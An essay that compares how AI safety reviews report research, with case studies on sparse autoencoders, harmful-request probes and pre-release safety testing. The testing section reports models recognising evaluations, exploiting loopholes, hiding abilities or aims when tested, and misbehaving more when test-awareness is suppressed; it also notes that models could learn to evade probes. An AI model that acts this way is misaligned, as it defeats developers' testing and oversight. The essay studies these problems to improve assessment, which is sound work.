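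More often, bad news about an agenda is scattered through its list of papers. Unlearning means trying to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more harmful, from a trained model. According to the theory of change in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, developers can "specifically erase" this knowledge much more cheaply than they could retrain the model. But the 18 outputs under the same heading include *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* and *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. Existing tests of unlearning are inconclusive, according to the title of the one listed critique.

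The entry starts with a confident claim that developers can erase knowledge, then lists papers whose titles suggest that they often can't. An expert will notice the contradiction and probably already knows the dispute, but a newcomer who reads only the summary and the theory of change will think the method works.

### What two hours can support

At two hours each, the roughly 70 agendas in the 2025 catalogue come to about 140 hours of work, not counting the time spent collecting links. Two hours is enough to find out what a group is trying to do, list most of its papers and look for published objections. Arb Research says that its team specialises in almost none of the subjects and used only public information. The team doesn't claim to have checked any results.

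The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that between 5 and 50 people work on AI control, and between 10 and 100 on monitoring models' written reasoning. These ranges reflect real uncertainty, but they are too wide for a donor to tell which agenda is short of people.

The number of links is also a poor measure of the field's growth. It rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research says that the team looked harder and that the field grew, by an estimated 20% or so a year. At that rate, the 300 links in 2024 would have become 360 in 2025, so most of the increase that year must have come from looking harder or counting more kinds of work.

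The critiques are also incomplete. The team searched for them in several ways, including through the papers that cite each work, but found that technical critiques are "somewhat rare" and warns that its coverage of even these is probably poor. An entry may therefore list no critiques because nobody has found fault with the work, because nobody outside the group has read it closely, or because the team missed its critics. The team also warns that the omission of a person or paper is not strong evidence against them.

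### Titles that did not exist

The three titles that a commenter reported as made up are the catalogue's most serious known error. They were in the entry on AE Studio, a company that looks for promising alignment ideas that others have overlooked. The entry also listed a critique called *The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage*, which did not seem to exist and whose web address contained "example-critique", as if a program had filled in a template. The commenter supplied three real titles. They suspected that a language model had invented the material and that nobody had caught it, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

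When another reader asked how much of the review was AI-written, an author replied that the team had written all of it, and pointed to the methods section. There, Arb Research says it used language models to extract details such as titles from links, sort papers and do the final formatting, one simple task at a time and under close supervision. The two accounts may be compatible, since a model could have made up a title during one of these tasks without writing any of the prose. Still, the supervision can't have been very close in this case, and the outside experts the team asked to check its drafts also missed the mistakes.

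The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* seems to have similar problems elsewhere. Two entries list the same paper on inoculation prompting, a technique in which developers ask a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards. One entry gives the first author as Nevan Wichers and the other as Said Boulite. The second entry also names Wichers among the people working on the subject, so Boulite is probably the mistake. A non-specialist can find errors like this by comparing the entries.

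Corrections sometimes work well. In 2023 a researcher who uses causal models to study AI agents wrote that his agenda probably had between four and eight full-time staff, and that several of its papers deserved a mention. One of the catalogue's authors thanked him and promised to edit the entry, which now gives his staff estimate. Gavin had invited such corrections by warning that the catalogue probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims.

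No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but the 2025 edition covers work up to the end of November 2025, so a new one would not be due yet. One author said in the comments that the team was thinking of updating the catalogue continuously instead of once a year. Arb Research expects the field to outgrow a list compiled by hand, even with help from language models. In 2025, the team's automatic search missed papers in systematic ways and its attempts to have AI reorganise the categories went badly, so people went through all the remaining links themselves.

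### Is it better to leave scores out?

The best argument for leaving out scores is that it lets a small team cover nearly everything. Larks wrote about far fewer groups in a year and found the work painful. If the 2025 team had needed a defensible grade for each of 70 agendas, it would have had to cover fewer of them or base the grades on two hours' reading by non-specialists. Some donors would use those grades even though they would be worth very little.

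Groups also seem to be more forthcoming when a review describes their work rather than grading it. FOCAL, a group that applies game theory to AI systems, sent in its own critique for the 2023 catalogue: "our theory of change is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". Few groups would probably volunteer that to someone about to grade them. But nobody has tested this by asking the same groups to help with both kinds of review, and Larks did get answers from many of the organisations he wrote to.

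The argument that readers can judge for themselves is weaker, because it holds mainly for readers who already know the field. Suppose a physics graduate has enough savings for six months and wants to try alignment research. She opens the 2025 catalogue and finds about 70 agendas in much the same format. She picks unlearning because it looks practical and has a clear purpose and 18 recent papers. An experienced researcher might have told her that its central claim is disputed and suggested two papers to read before deciding.

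Arb Research knows that its catalogue can't replace that conversation. One of its stated aims is to help readers find out whom to talk to "for actual information", so it lists names. This works if those people reply to strangers. The entry on unlearning would also help the graduate more if it said that several of the papers listed below it dispute whether the method really removes anything. Somebody who had spent two hours on the entry could have added that without grading unlearning.

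## How expert assessments for governments are written

Like the physics graduate with the 2025 catalogue, a civil servant drafting rules on testing AI models can find out which methods exist and who works on them, but not how far to rely on any of them. She also needs a source that her minister and other countries' ministers will accept, and a blog post by Larks or Soares isn't enough. Governments commission consensus assessments mainly for readers like her.

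### From Bletchley Park to the finished text

The *International AI Safety Report* goes back to November 2023, when world leaders at a summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for an evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. The first edition came out in January 2025. Planning for the second began the next month, and it appeared in February 2026.

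Bengio and colleagues list 34 writers, including Bengio as Chair. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were the lead writers, and three others led chapters. Several groups then reviewed the draft.

| Stage | Who takes part | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The 34 writers | Write it |
| Review of early drafts | Outside specialists in each subject | Comment |
| Review of the full draft | Nominees of 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations; 24 senior advisers; 18 industry reviewers; about 30 civil society groups | Comment |
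| Revision | The writers and the Chair | Decide which comments to use |

The nominees form an Expert Advisory Panel, which gave only technical feedback. Britain has a larger role than the other governments. Its AI Security Institute runs the report's secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and the Crown owns the copyright.

### Who has the last word

The text does not need any government's approval. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and the writers and Chair used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". Suppose a draft states that users can easily get round a certain safeguard, and a nominee from a country with a large AI industry wants to cut the word "easily". The writers may cut it if she shows them better evidence, but they can also keep it over her objection. In the United Nations' climate reports, by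 contrast, government delegates must agree to every sentence of the summary.

As Chair, Bengio is responsible for the whole report but does not have to agree with every line. If he and a chapter's writers disagree, he presumably decides, but the published account of the process does not describe a vote or any other way to settle the disagreement.

"Consensus" therefore describes the report's aim better than its procedure. A few dozen people write it under one chair's direction, after consulting very widely.

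Under this procedure, no government can weaken a sentence by refusing to agree to it. The writers can still soften a sentence themselves, perhaps because they hope the same governments will back the next edition. The procedure doesn't require them to publish the comments or say which ones they rejected, so readers lack the evidence to detect softening.

### The missing American signature

When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The US Department of Commerce had put its name to the 2025 edition. The 2026 list of countries and organisations with a nominee on the advisory panel includes China but not the United States.

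It is unclear whether American officials objected to anything in the text. They may have been avoiding international commitments in general, since their government had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

The report did not need every government's agreement, so American officials could refuse to sign it but could not use that refusal to force changes. They refused, and the writers published it anyway. The report probably lost little expertise as a result, because researchers at American universities helped to write it and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers.

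The United States' refusal to endorse the account of the risks made it somewhat less legitimate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites estimates that the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. A government in that position can more easily dismiss an account it never endorsed. Bengio said that wider agreement would have been better, though the refusal was largely symbolic.

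### Uncertainty, disagreement and advice

The 2025 edition frankly acknowledged that its experts "continue to disagree" about what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. This is of little use to a policymaker unless she also learns who disagrees about what, and why.

Bengio and colleagues are often more specific in the 2026 edition. They say progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or become much faster if AI systems speed up AI research. Nearly every expert could accept this, partly because it excludes almost nothing. To give policymakers something more definite, they added scenarios and forecasts that draw on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters.

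Expert assessments for governments are most useful when they distinguish whether a harm happens from how common it is. People use AI to run scams, blackmail others and make sexual images of people without their consent. Bengio and colleagues regard these harms as well documented, but they add that systematic data on frequency and severity remains limited, which shows officials what research to commission next.

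Readers have to be more careful when these assessments report that several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. Such a result doesn't show that the models can provide that help, though a hurried reader could easily think it does.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" instead of recommending policies. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The report doesn't say which mistake is worse, but it does judge how strong the evidence is for both the risks and the safeguards. It also points out that most risk management is still voluntary, and leaves readers to decide whether it should be compulsory.

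The volume still contains some advice. Two ministers wrote forewords, and in his, Ashwini Vaishnaw of India called responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data essential. Bengio gives his own policy opinions elsewhere. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview Transformer published on the day of the launch, he argued that reaching an international agreement is in countries' rational interest. He was speaking as a researcher, not as Chair, but a minister who hears from him in both roles may not distinguish between them.

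Choosing what to cover is also a judgement. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the United Nations panel. The narrower scope does not mean that problems such as biased hiring software have gone away.

### Choosing research priorities in Singapore

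The Singapore Consensus is for people who want to know what research to support. Singapore convened researchers in April 2025 and again in May 2026, and each meeting led to an edition.

Casper, Mindermann and their co-writers updated the 2025 text for the 2026 edition, using proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent lists of priorities. They sent the draft to the people at the meeting and to a 14-member steering committee. Officials are more directly involved than in Bengio's report, because staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority sit on the steering committee and help to coordinate the writing. The writers describe how they looked for broad agreement but mention no vote or scoring system, so a topic could have been included because many participants thought it vital or because nobody objected to it.

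Ranking is limited. The 2025 edition had three broad areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, and controlling systems after release. Casper and Mindermann added a fourth, helping society to withstand misuse and failures, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also called three needs critical: preventing and withstanding the growing misuse of AI, making openly downloadable models safer, and testing and controlling systems that can undermine human oversight.

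They then list about 35 research directions under seven headings, from cyberattacks to mental health. They present them all as the ones experts judge most urgent, but don't rank them. A funder who can afford three projects will learn which themes the group cares about, but will have to choose the projects some other way.

Neither the executive summary nor these lists name any research that should stop. Casper and Mindermann come closest when they discuss child safety, where they call the science comparatively mature and say the main constraint is getting people to adopt common standards and safeguards that others can't easily remove. A funder could reasonably conclude that another paper on detecting abusive images would help less than work on standards.

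Elsewhere, a weakness tends to become a reason for more research, since a list of priorities has no natural place for advice to do less of something. Casper and Mindermann observe that researchers keep introducing benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models), which people then game or exhaust. The first item on their list of challenges is to keep developing new ones, which may well be right, because old tests stop being useful. They also acknowledge that laboratory results often translate badly to the real world.

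They also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This comes close to a policy recommendation, even though they exclude policy research from the document. A companion report is more practical and gives ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks on their own. One is "least privilege", the rule that an agent should have no more access than its task requires.

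Some of the wording is strong, even though so many people agreed on it. Casper and Mindermann warn that a major biological attack with AI's help "may be possible within months or years", in a text that staff of rival American and Chinese companies commented on. They are more guarded about blame. They name Anthropic when they describe the growing cyber abilities of one of its models, but they refer to the companies that fail to stop customers making fake nude images only as "some commercial providers".

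### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the broadest mandate of the three. The August 2025 resolution that created it also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Fudan University describes the two as complementary, with the panel supplying scientific evidence and governments discussing policy in the Dialogue. The panel's members come from 37 countries, with no more than two from each, and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

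The members first met in March 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, a few days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. They had about four months to cover seven domains, including agriculture, the economy and human rights, while Bengio and colleagues had a year for a narrower subject.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements. Its members, like the *International AI Safety Report*'s writers, had full discretion over what to include. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus.

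These two aims can conflict. Suppose 12 of the 40 members believe that a popular safety method doesn't work, and the other 28 are unsure. The report can't present the 12 members' view as a finding. It can include the view as a disagreement, but only if the members agree that the disagreement is important enough to report. Otherwise, readers won't learn that nearly a third of the panel believes the method doesn't work.

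Though cautious, the members reach some severe conclusions. They write that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence is accumulating that agents already violate them. Panels may find it easier to agree on a bleak statement about the whole field than on one about a particular method, because nobody's own project is at stake.

The panel's promise not to prescribe policy has been harder to keep strictly. The National reported that the *Preliminary Report* urged governments to cooperate more and invest in technical expertise. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel's second thematic brief, from November 2026, advised countries to choose technology based on the problem they want to solve, their resources and their national priorities. Few governments would object to that advice. The panel also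 pointed out that countries can benefit from AI by adapting openly available models or building narrower systems for particular tasks, which is more substantial advice and useful to a country that can't afford to develop a leading model.

Emphasis can also favour a policy. The panel describes the same evidence dilemma as Bengio and colleagues, but its executive summary mentions only the danger that evidence will arrive too late, not the danger of acting too early on bad evidence. A minister who reads only that summary will probably feel more pressure to regulate, even though nobody has recommended it.

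The *Preliminary Report* is a first attempt, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to deepen its evidence through consultations and further briefs. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Why governments want assessments like these

Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and that institutions which lose this balance also lose their authority. A report by five excellent researchers in California might be more accurate than any of these assessments and still have no influence in Nairobi. Kenya nominated a member of the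 advisory panel for Bengio's report, so Kenyan officials can ask someone their own government chose whether the text is sound.

Most governments also have few other sources for such assessments. The United Nations panel notes that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. According to Mila, the panel's co-chairs described their report as a common baseline for all governments, not just those of the few countries where companies develop AI. If negotiators from two countries accept the same account of biological risks, they can spend their time deciding how to respond.

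Readers of these assessments also rely less on one person's expectations about the future. A writer who shared Soares's belief in a sharp left turn could still argue for it in the *International AI Safety Report*, but would have to persuade colleagues who doubt it. Companies and civil society groups with very different interests would then comment on the draft. This process should catch many factual errors and some eccentric judgements. It is less likely to catch a mistake that most experts share, and readers still have to trust the writers to choose sensibly among the comments.

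Wide consultation also takes longer than working alone, when a reviewer can change a verdict the same day. According to Transformer, the *International AI Safety Report* published an interim update in October 2025 because its team thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

Casper and Mindermann drew partly on the *International AI Safety Report* for their proposals, and Bengio has a leading role in all three assessments. If an official finds the same warning in all three, the agreement is good evidence of what a large and overlapping group of experts will accept, but it should count for less than agreement among three groups that had worked separately.

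## The same research in different reviews

Anyone can compare what different reviewers told their readers about research whose results are public. The comparison can cover whether each reviewer named the method, reported negative results, explained how far the method falls short, suggested that people work on something else, and identified who disagrees. Drafts and comments would prove that an expert assessment was softened, but only the writing teams can see them.

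Sparse autoencoders and pre-release safety testing both suit this comparison. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for looking inside language models, did badly in several tests published in 2025. Pre-release safety testing has different problems, and several reviewers have written about it.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. These numbers seem to encode concepts, but a single number usually plays a part in many of them, so nobody can read an activation directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

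activation ≈ (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

The dictionary may have 131,000 entries, called latents, but only a small fraction of them have a strength above zero at any point in the text. In one common design, training achieves this by minimising

error in rebuilding the activation + λ × number of active latents

where λ sets how much the researchers care about keeping the list of active latents short. Nobody tells the network which concepts to find. Researchers look at the passages that switch on a latent and guess what it stands for. One latent might respond to question marks and another, they hope, to deception.

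In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind mainly aimed to build sparse autoencoders for larger models and do more basic research on them. If an autoencoder's dictionary matched the model's concepts, a developer could check whether the latent for deception was active while the model was talking to a customer.

But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the dictionary with, so the team decided to test whether sparse autoencoders could do a practical job better than simpler methods.

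### The test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and others on that team published the results in March 2025. The task was to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the user adds a jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). They used Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that anyone can download.

The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The competing probe used the autoencoder's latents and was limited to a few of them, or even one. The team expected this limit to help with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only latents for, say, danger and violence should ignore accidental patterns in the training examples that a linear probe can pick up.

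The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of these prompts looked harmful but were not. For example, a user might quote an alarming request and ask the model to repeat it in capital letters. A probe that reacted only to alarming words would misclassify these prompts.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, which means it would score a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 999 times in 1,000. A probe with a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 latents fit them and handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected sparse autoencoders to win. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

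A further experiment suggests one reason. The team passed the activations through an autoencoder and trained a linear probe on the rebuilt versions. This reduced performance by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information that helps to recognise harm in an unfamiliar form.

This was still only one task, and the linear probe did so well on it that the autoencoder could at best have matched it. The autoencoder also helped the team find a flaw in the data. While checking an early version, they noticed that a latent for question marks was very good at separating harmless prompts from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. If the team hadn't fixed this, the linear probe would probably have learned the same difference and done worse. Smith and colleagues think they could have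 found the flaw in other ways, given more time.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on a much wider range of datasets and under difficult conditions, such as very little training data or many wrong labels. It reported that autoencoders sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the two lead authors wrote that promising results kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger method to compare with, which discouraged them because "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

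People who find the opposite of what they hoped for deserve some extra trust. But Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so this was not a fully independent check on DeepMind's result. Smith and colleagues also cite other groups' disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and on steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations).

### The change of plan and the objections

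Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", and guessed that their field had invested too much in the method. They still thought it useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and the team later released a new set of SAEs for newer Gemma models. In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up trying to understand models completely and now preferred work it could test on concrete problems.

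Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the test was weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders than the team believed. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. The experiment mainly tested whether a classifier does better when it can use only a few sensible concepts. If it doesn't, that counts against interpretability more generally, because even a perfect list of concepts would not have helped.

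Someone else in the same discussion pointed out that the model may have a concept close but not identical to harmful intent. An autoencoder that correctly found the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on the human one. The commenter suggested predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, instead of how people have labelled the prompt. That seems a fairer test of whether a tool reveals how a model works.

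A member of DeepMind's team replied that the team had changed its plans because of several failures combined. Sparse autoencoders had missed some concepts and split others up oddly, and their few successes were in rather contrived settings. Developers also need to detect harmful intent whether or not the model has a neat concept for it.

Marks had never expected a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts, but he agreed that people who had hoped for one should change their minds a good deal. By the end, both sides saw the method as a way to suggest hypotheses for researchers to check, and they mainly disagreed about how much that is worth.

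The linear probe has its own weaknesses, some of which the blog Astral Codex Ten covers in *The Story So Far*, an explainer on interpretability. A probe can be biased towards the contexts its makers thought to include. If developers use the probe to punish a model for having a concept, the model may learn to represent the concept in a way the probe doesn't detect. DeepMind tested its probe on new jailbreaks, but not on a model trained to escape it.

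Researchers have continued to argue about the method. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, explain mathematically why standard versions generally fail to recover a model's true features, with some coming out too weak and others vanishing. They also propose a remedy, so they evidently think the method is worth repairing. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* partly defends the method but concedes that autoencoders explain only about 80% of the variation in a model's activations. In February 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* asked whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines at all.

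### What reviewers told their readers about it

| Question | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025 entry | Gavin's editorial, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they name the method? | No, only interpretability in general | Yes | No, only "mech interp" |
| Do they report negative results? | In general terms: "rarely competitive performance-wise in practice" | In the title of a critique: "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks" | No, it came out before them |
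| Do they say how far the method falls short? | No figures | Not in the summary | No |
| Do they suggest moving effort elsewhere? | No | Only in the same title: "Deprioritising SAE Research" | In effect: "probably has its share of people by now" |
| Do they identify who disagrees? | No: "significant debate among experts" | By linking to critiques | No |

Only the catalogue mentions the results, in a list of links. The summary in the *Sparse Coding* entry of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety still presents the hopeful view that researchers will break a model's activations into basic components and use them to spot deception. The entry on unlearning similarly puts a confident theory of change above papers that dispute it, but the titles under *Sparse Coding* are more informative. Readers who skim them will learn that a research team found negative results and changed its priorities, though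 they have to follow the link to find out which team it was and what it tested.

She could also learn where some of the researchers went. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), Arb Research lists Nanda among the people involved and estimates that the agenda has 30 to 60 full-time staff, compared with 50 to 100 for sparse coding. Both ranges are wide, but they suggest many people were still working on sparse coding in the year DeepMind's team turned away from it.

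Gavin's 2023 advice looks good in hindsight. He gave it more than a year before Smith and colleagues published their results and made a similar guess about their own field. But he meant research on models' inner workings in general, and they meant sparse autoencoders, so how well sparse autoencoders worked doesn't determine whether his advice was right.

By 2025 Gavin was more positive about the area. He wrote that publicly available interpretability tools "sometimes work somewhat", and one of his examples was a large company that uses sparse autoencoders to find personal information. He left DeepMind's negative results out of that part of the editorial. Gavin didn't need a committee's approval and was willing to be rude about other things, so an omission like this does not by itself show that colleagues toned a text down.

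Bengio and colleagues also leave out the results, but their general verdict is fairly harsh. They write that methods for interpreting a model's internal workings are neither common nor "known to be competitive with other evaluation techniques", and that developers have made little use of them in real products. A civil servant who reads this will understand that she can't rely on interpretability to show that a model is safe.

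She won't learn that a very simple tool did extremely well and outperformed a much-studied one. The simple tool, a linear probe, also reads a model's activations, and Smith and colleagues think developers could use such probes now as monitors for unsafe behaviour that take little compute. Bengio and colleagues do mention monitors of this general kind, calling them an efficient way to detect deception but adding that current methods "lack robustness and reliability". An official deciding what to ask of companies would benefit from knowing which methods have worked in which tests.

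### Softening, or something else?

Publication dates explain little of the difference between the reviews. Smith and colleagues published eleven months before the *International AI Safety Report*, and Google DeepMind was among the companies that reviewed the report's draft. Nanda's talk in December 2025 and the newer work on whether autoencoders beat random baselines probably came too late to have much influence.

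The intended reader is a much better explanation for why Bengio and colleagues don't name sparse autoencoders. They cover 17 kinds of safeguard in about a dozen pages, from filtering training data to watermarking images, and interpretability shares one of the 17 with mathematical proofs of safety. Sparse autoencoders are one technique within interpretability, and a minister's adviser could reasonably do without the name. They do name some other methods, such as adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and train it to resist, but they say nearly every leading developer uses it, so an official is much more likely to come across it.

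Some of the vagueness is also warranted. Smith and colleagues write that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental problems with sparse autoencoders from fixable ones. Given Marks's objections, "significant debate among experts" is accurate. But the phrase covers both interpretability and mathematical proofs, and readers don't learn what the experts disagree about. The writers could have added that, in a 2025 test, a simple classifier beat a popular interpretability tool at recognising harmful requests. Both sides accept that this happened, and reporting it would not amount to a recommendation.

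The writers can only have softened their assessments if they believed something harsher than they published. There is a little evidence about one of them, Stephen Casper, who helped to write the *International AI Safety Report* and was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus. In May 2024 he published ten predictions about the next results on sparse autoencoders, and he discussed how they turned out in *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research*. A forum moderator who recommended that post wrote, in summarising his view, that interpretability "isn't yet practically helpful".

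"Rarely competitive performance-wise in practice" is much the same opinion in more formal language. Casper was one of 34 writers and may not have drafted that sentence, but the joint text makes, in general terms, a criticism he had already made in public. It omits only his particular example, and the intended reader seems enough to explain why.

The expert assessment, written for governments, is blunter about unlearning than the catalogue's confident summary. Bengio and colleagues write that current methods "can be non-robust and have unintended effects on other capabilities". The physics graduate choosing a project would have got a better warning from the assessment than from the catalogue.

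### Safety testing before release

Developers test a new model before release to find out, for example, whether it can help someone attack a computer network or will deceive its users. The results are much less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them all.

| Question | Bengio and colleagues, key developments, February 2026 | Casper and Mindermann, executive summary and policy notes, July 2026 | Gavin's editorial, 2025 |
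|---|---|---|---|
| Do they name the problem? | Reliable testing "has become harder to conduct" | "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" | "The looming end of evals" |
| Do they report what goes wrong? | Models recognise tests and exploit loopholes | Models may hide abilities or bad aims when they recognise a test | The same problems, with figures for named models |
| Do they say how bad it is? | Dangerous abilities "could go undetected" | No figures | "We don't really know how much pressure" |
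| Do they suggest where effort should go? | No | Yes, to tests that still work when a model recognises them | No |
| Do they identify who disagrees? | No | No | No |

Gavin's heading is the most dramatic, but the three texts make similar claims. All three say that models can increasingly undermine the tests, and none says how much test results mislead developers overall. "Looming end" is a forecast, and a rather uncertain one, since Gavin admits that nobody knows how much pressure the tests are under.

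The reviews differ more in the evidence they present than in their conclusions. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and more often exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers may release a model without noticing a dangerous ability. The list itself doesn't include evidence for these trends.

Gavin reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. Readers can look up these figures, which cover only two models. The figures support the claim that models are recognising tests more often, but don't show that models behave differently when they do.

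Anthropic researchers altered Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, then put it in artificial situations designed to elicit bad behaviour. According to Gavin, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The altered model still behaved better than Opus 4.1. Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them, although altering a model's activations could also disturb its behaviour in other ways.

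This experiment is a use of interpretability, and Nanda cites it to support his team's new direction because simple steering worked better than more complicated methods. A reviewer who dismissed interpretability altogether because of DeepMind's results would have missed this. Bengio and colleagues do mention that Anthropic began analysing its models' internal workings in 2025 to study the models' situational awareness.

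Gavin also reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did so well on Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that the tests could no longer easily rule out a higher level of risk. Anthropic therefore relied partly on a survey of its staff when it decided to release the model. He adds that outside testers sometimes get only a week with a model before release, and that Google's Gemini 2.5 seems to have had no outside tests at that stage.

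Casper and Mindermann raise a newer problem. Developers increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests, so the people in charge may struggle to check how the supervision works. Casper and Mindermann want research on ways to verify it.

The passages on safety testing don't fit a general charge that joint drafting weakens bad news. Safety testing is an obvious place to look for that effect, because companies rely on these tests when they tell governments that a model is safe to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, yet Bengio and colleagues state the problem near the front, without a "may" or a "some experts believe", and explain the danger in the next two sentences. Casper and Mindermann are about as direct, although people from the same three companies contributed to their text.

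A narrower criticism, that large groups of authors avoid singling people out, might be fair. Bengio and colleagues attribute the difficulty of testing to changes in the models, so no testing team has to feel that its work has failed. Many testers would probably welcome the sentence, since it is a good argument for funding better tests. By contrast, a sentence saying that sparse autoencoders lose to linear probes would disappoint particular people who have spent years on that method. Gavin names the company that surveyed its own staff and the model that apparently went without outside tests, whereas the list of key developments names no company. This fits the criticism, but an author might also leave out names to keep a list short.

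### Why two cases are not enough

These cases can't show how often softening happens, because they were not a random sample and both subjects have unusually good public evidence of failure. Interpretability researchers may also be readier than most to publish bad news about their own methods. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, wrote a song mocking sparse autoencoders, and in his notes to it in *Methodological disaster zone* he gives his opinion that interpretability researchers do more "hand-wringing" about methods and setbacks than anyone else in AI.

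Even in this field, published negative results were rare until recently. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* described the published evidence that sparse autoencoders fail at practical tasks as "surprisingly few" results. If a team abandons a method without publishing, nobody can compare a review with what the team found.

For a better test, someone who hadn't read the reviews could collect thirty negative results on different safety methods, all published at least six months before the next *International AI Safety Report* and the next Shallow Review. A second person could then count how many of them each review mentioned, and judge how plainly. If the *International AI Safety Report* left out many more results than the Shallow Review, the difference might still come from its shorter length or its different readers. To rule that out, the second person would also need the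 drafts, to see which results the writers had first included and later removed.

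## Whether expert grades agree and hold up

Soares and Thomas judged Eliciting Latent Knowledge in the same year and reached opposite conclusions. Two people can disagree for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about grading in general. But a donor needs to know whether a grade reflects the work or mostly the grader's taste, and asking many more people is one way to find out.

### Scores for 76 areas of research

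O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to score 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, grouped into 20 categories. They invited 515 people, starting with the first authors of papers on each subject, and 53 (about 10%) replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated the areas within them.

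They rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that solving an area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The other was that about $10 million of extra money over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called the average answers importance and tractability, and multiplied them:

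promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The ranking covers 76 areas and excludes another 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either question.

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 |
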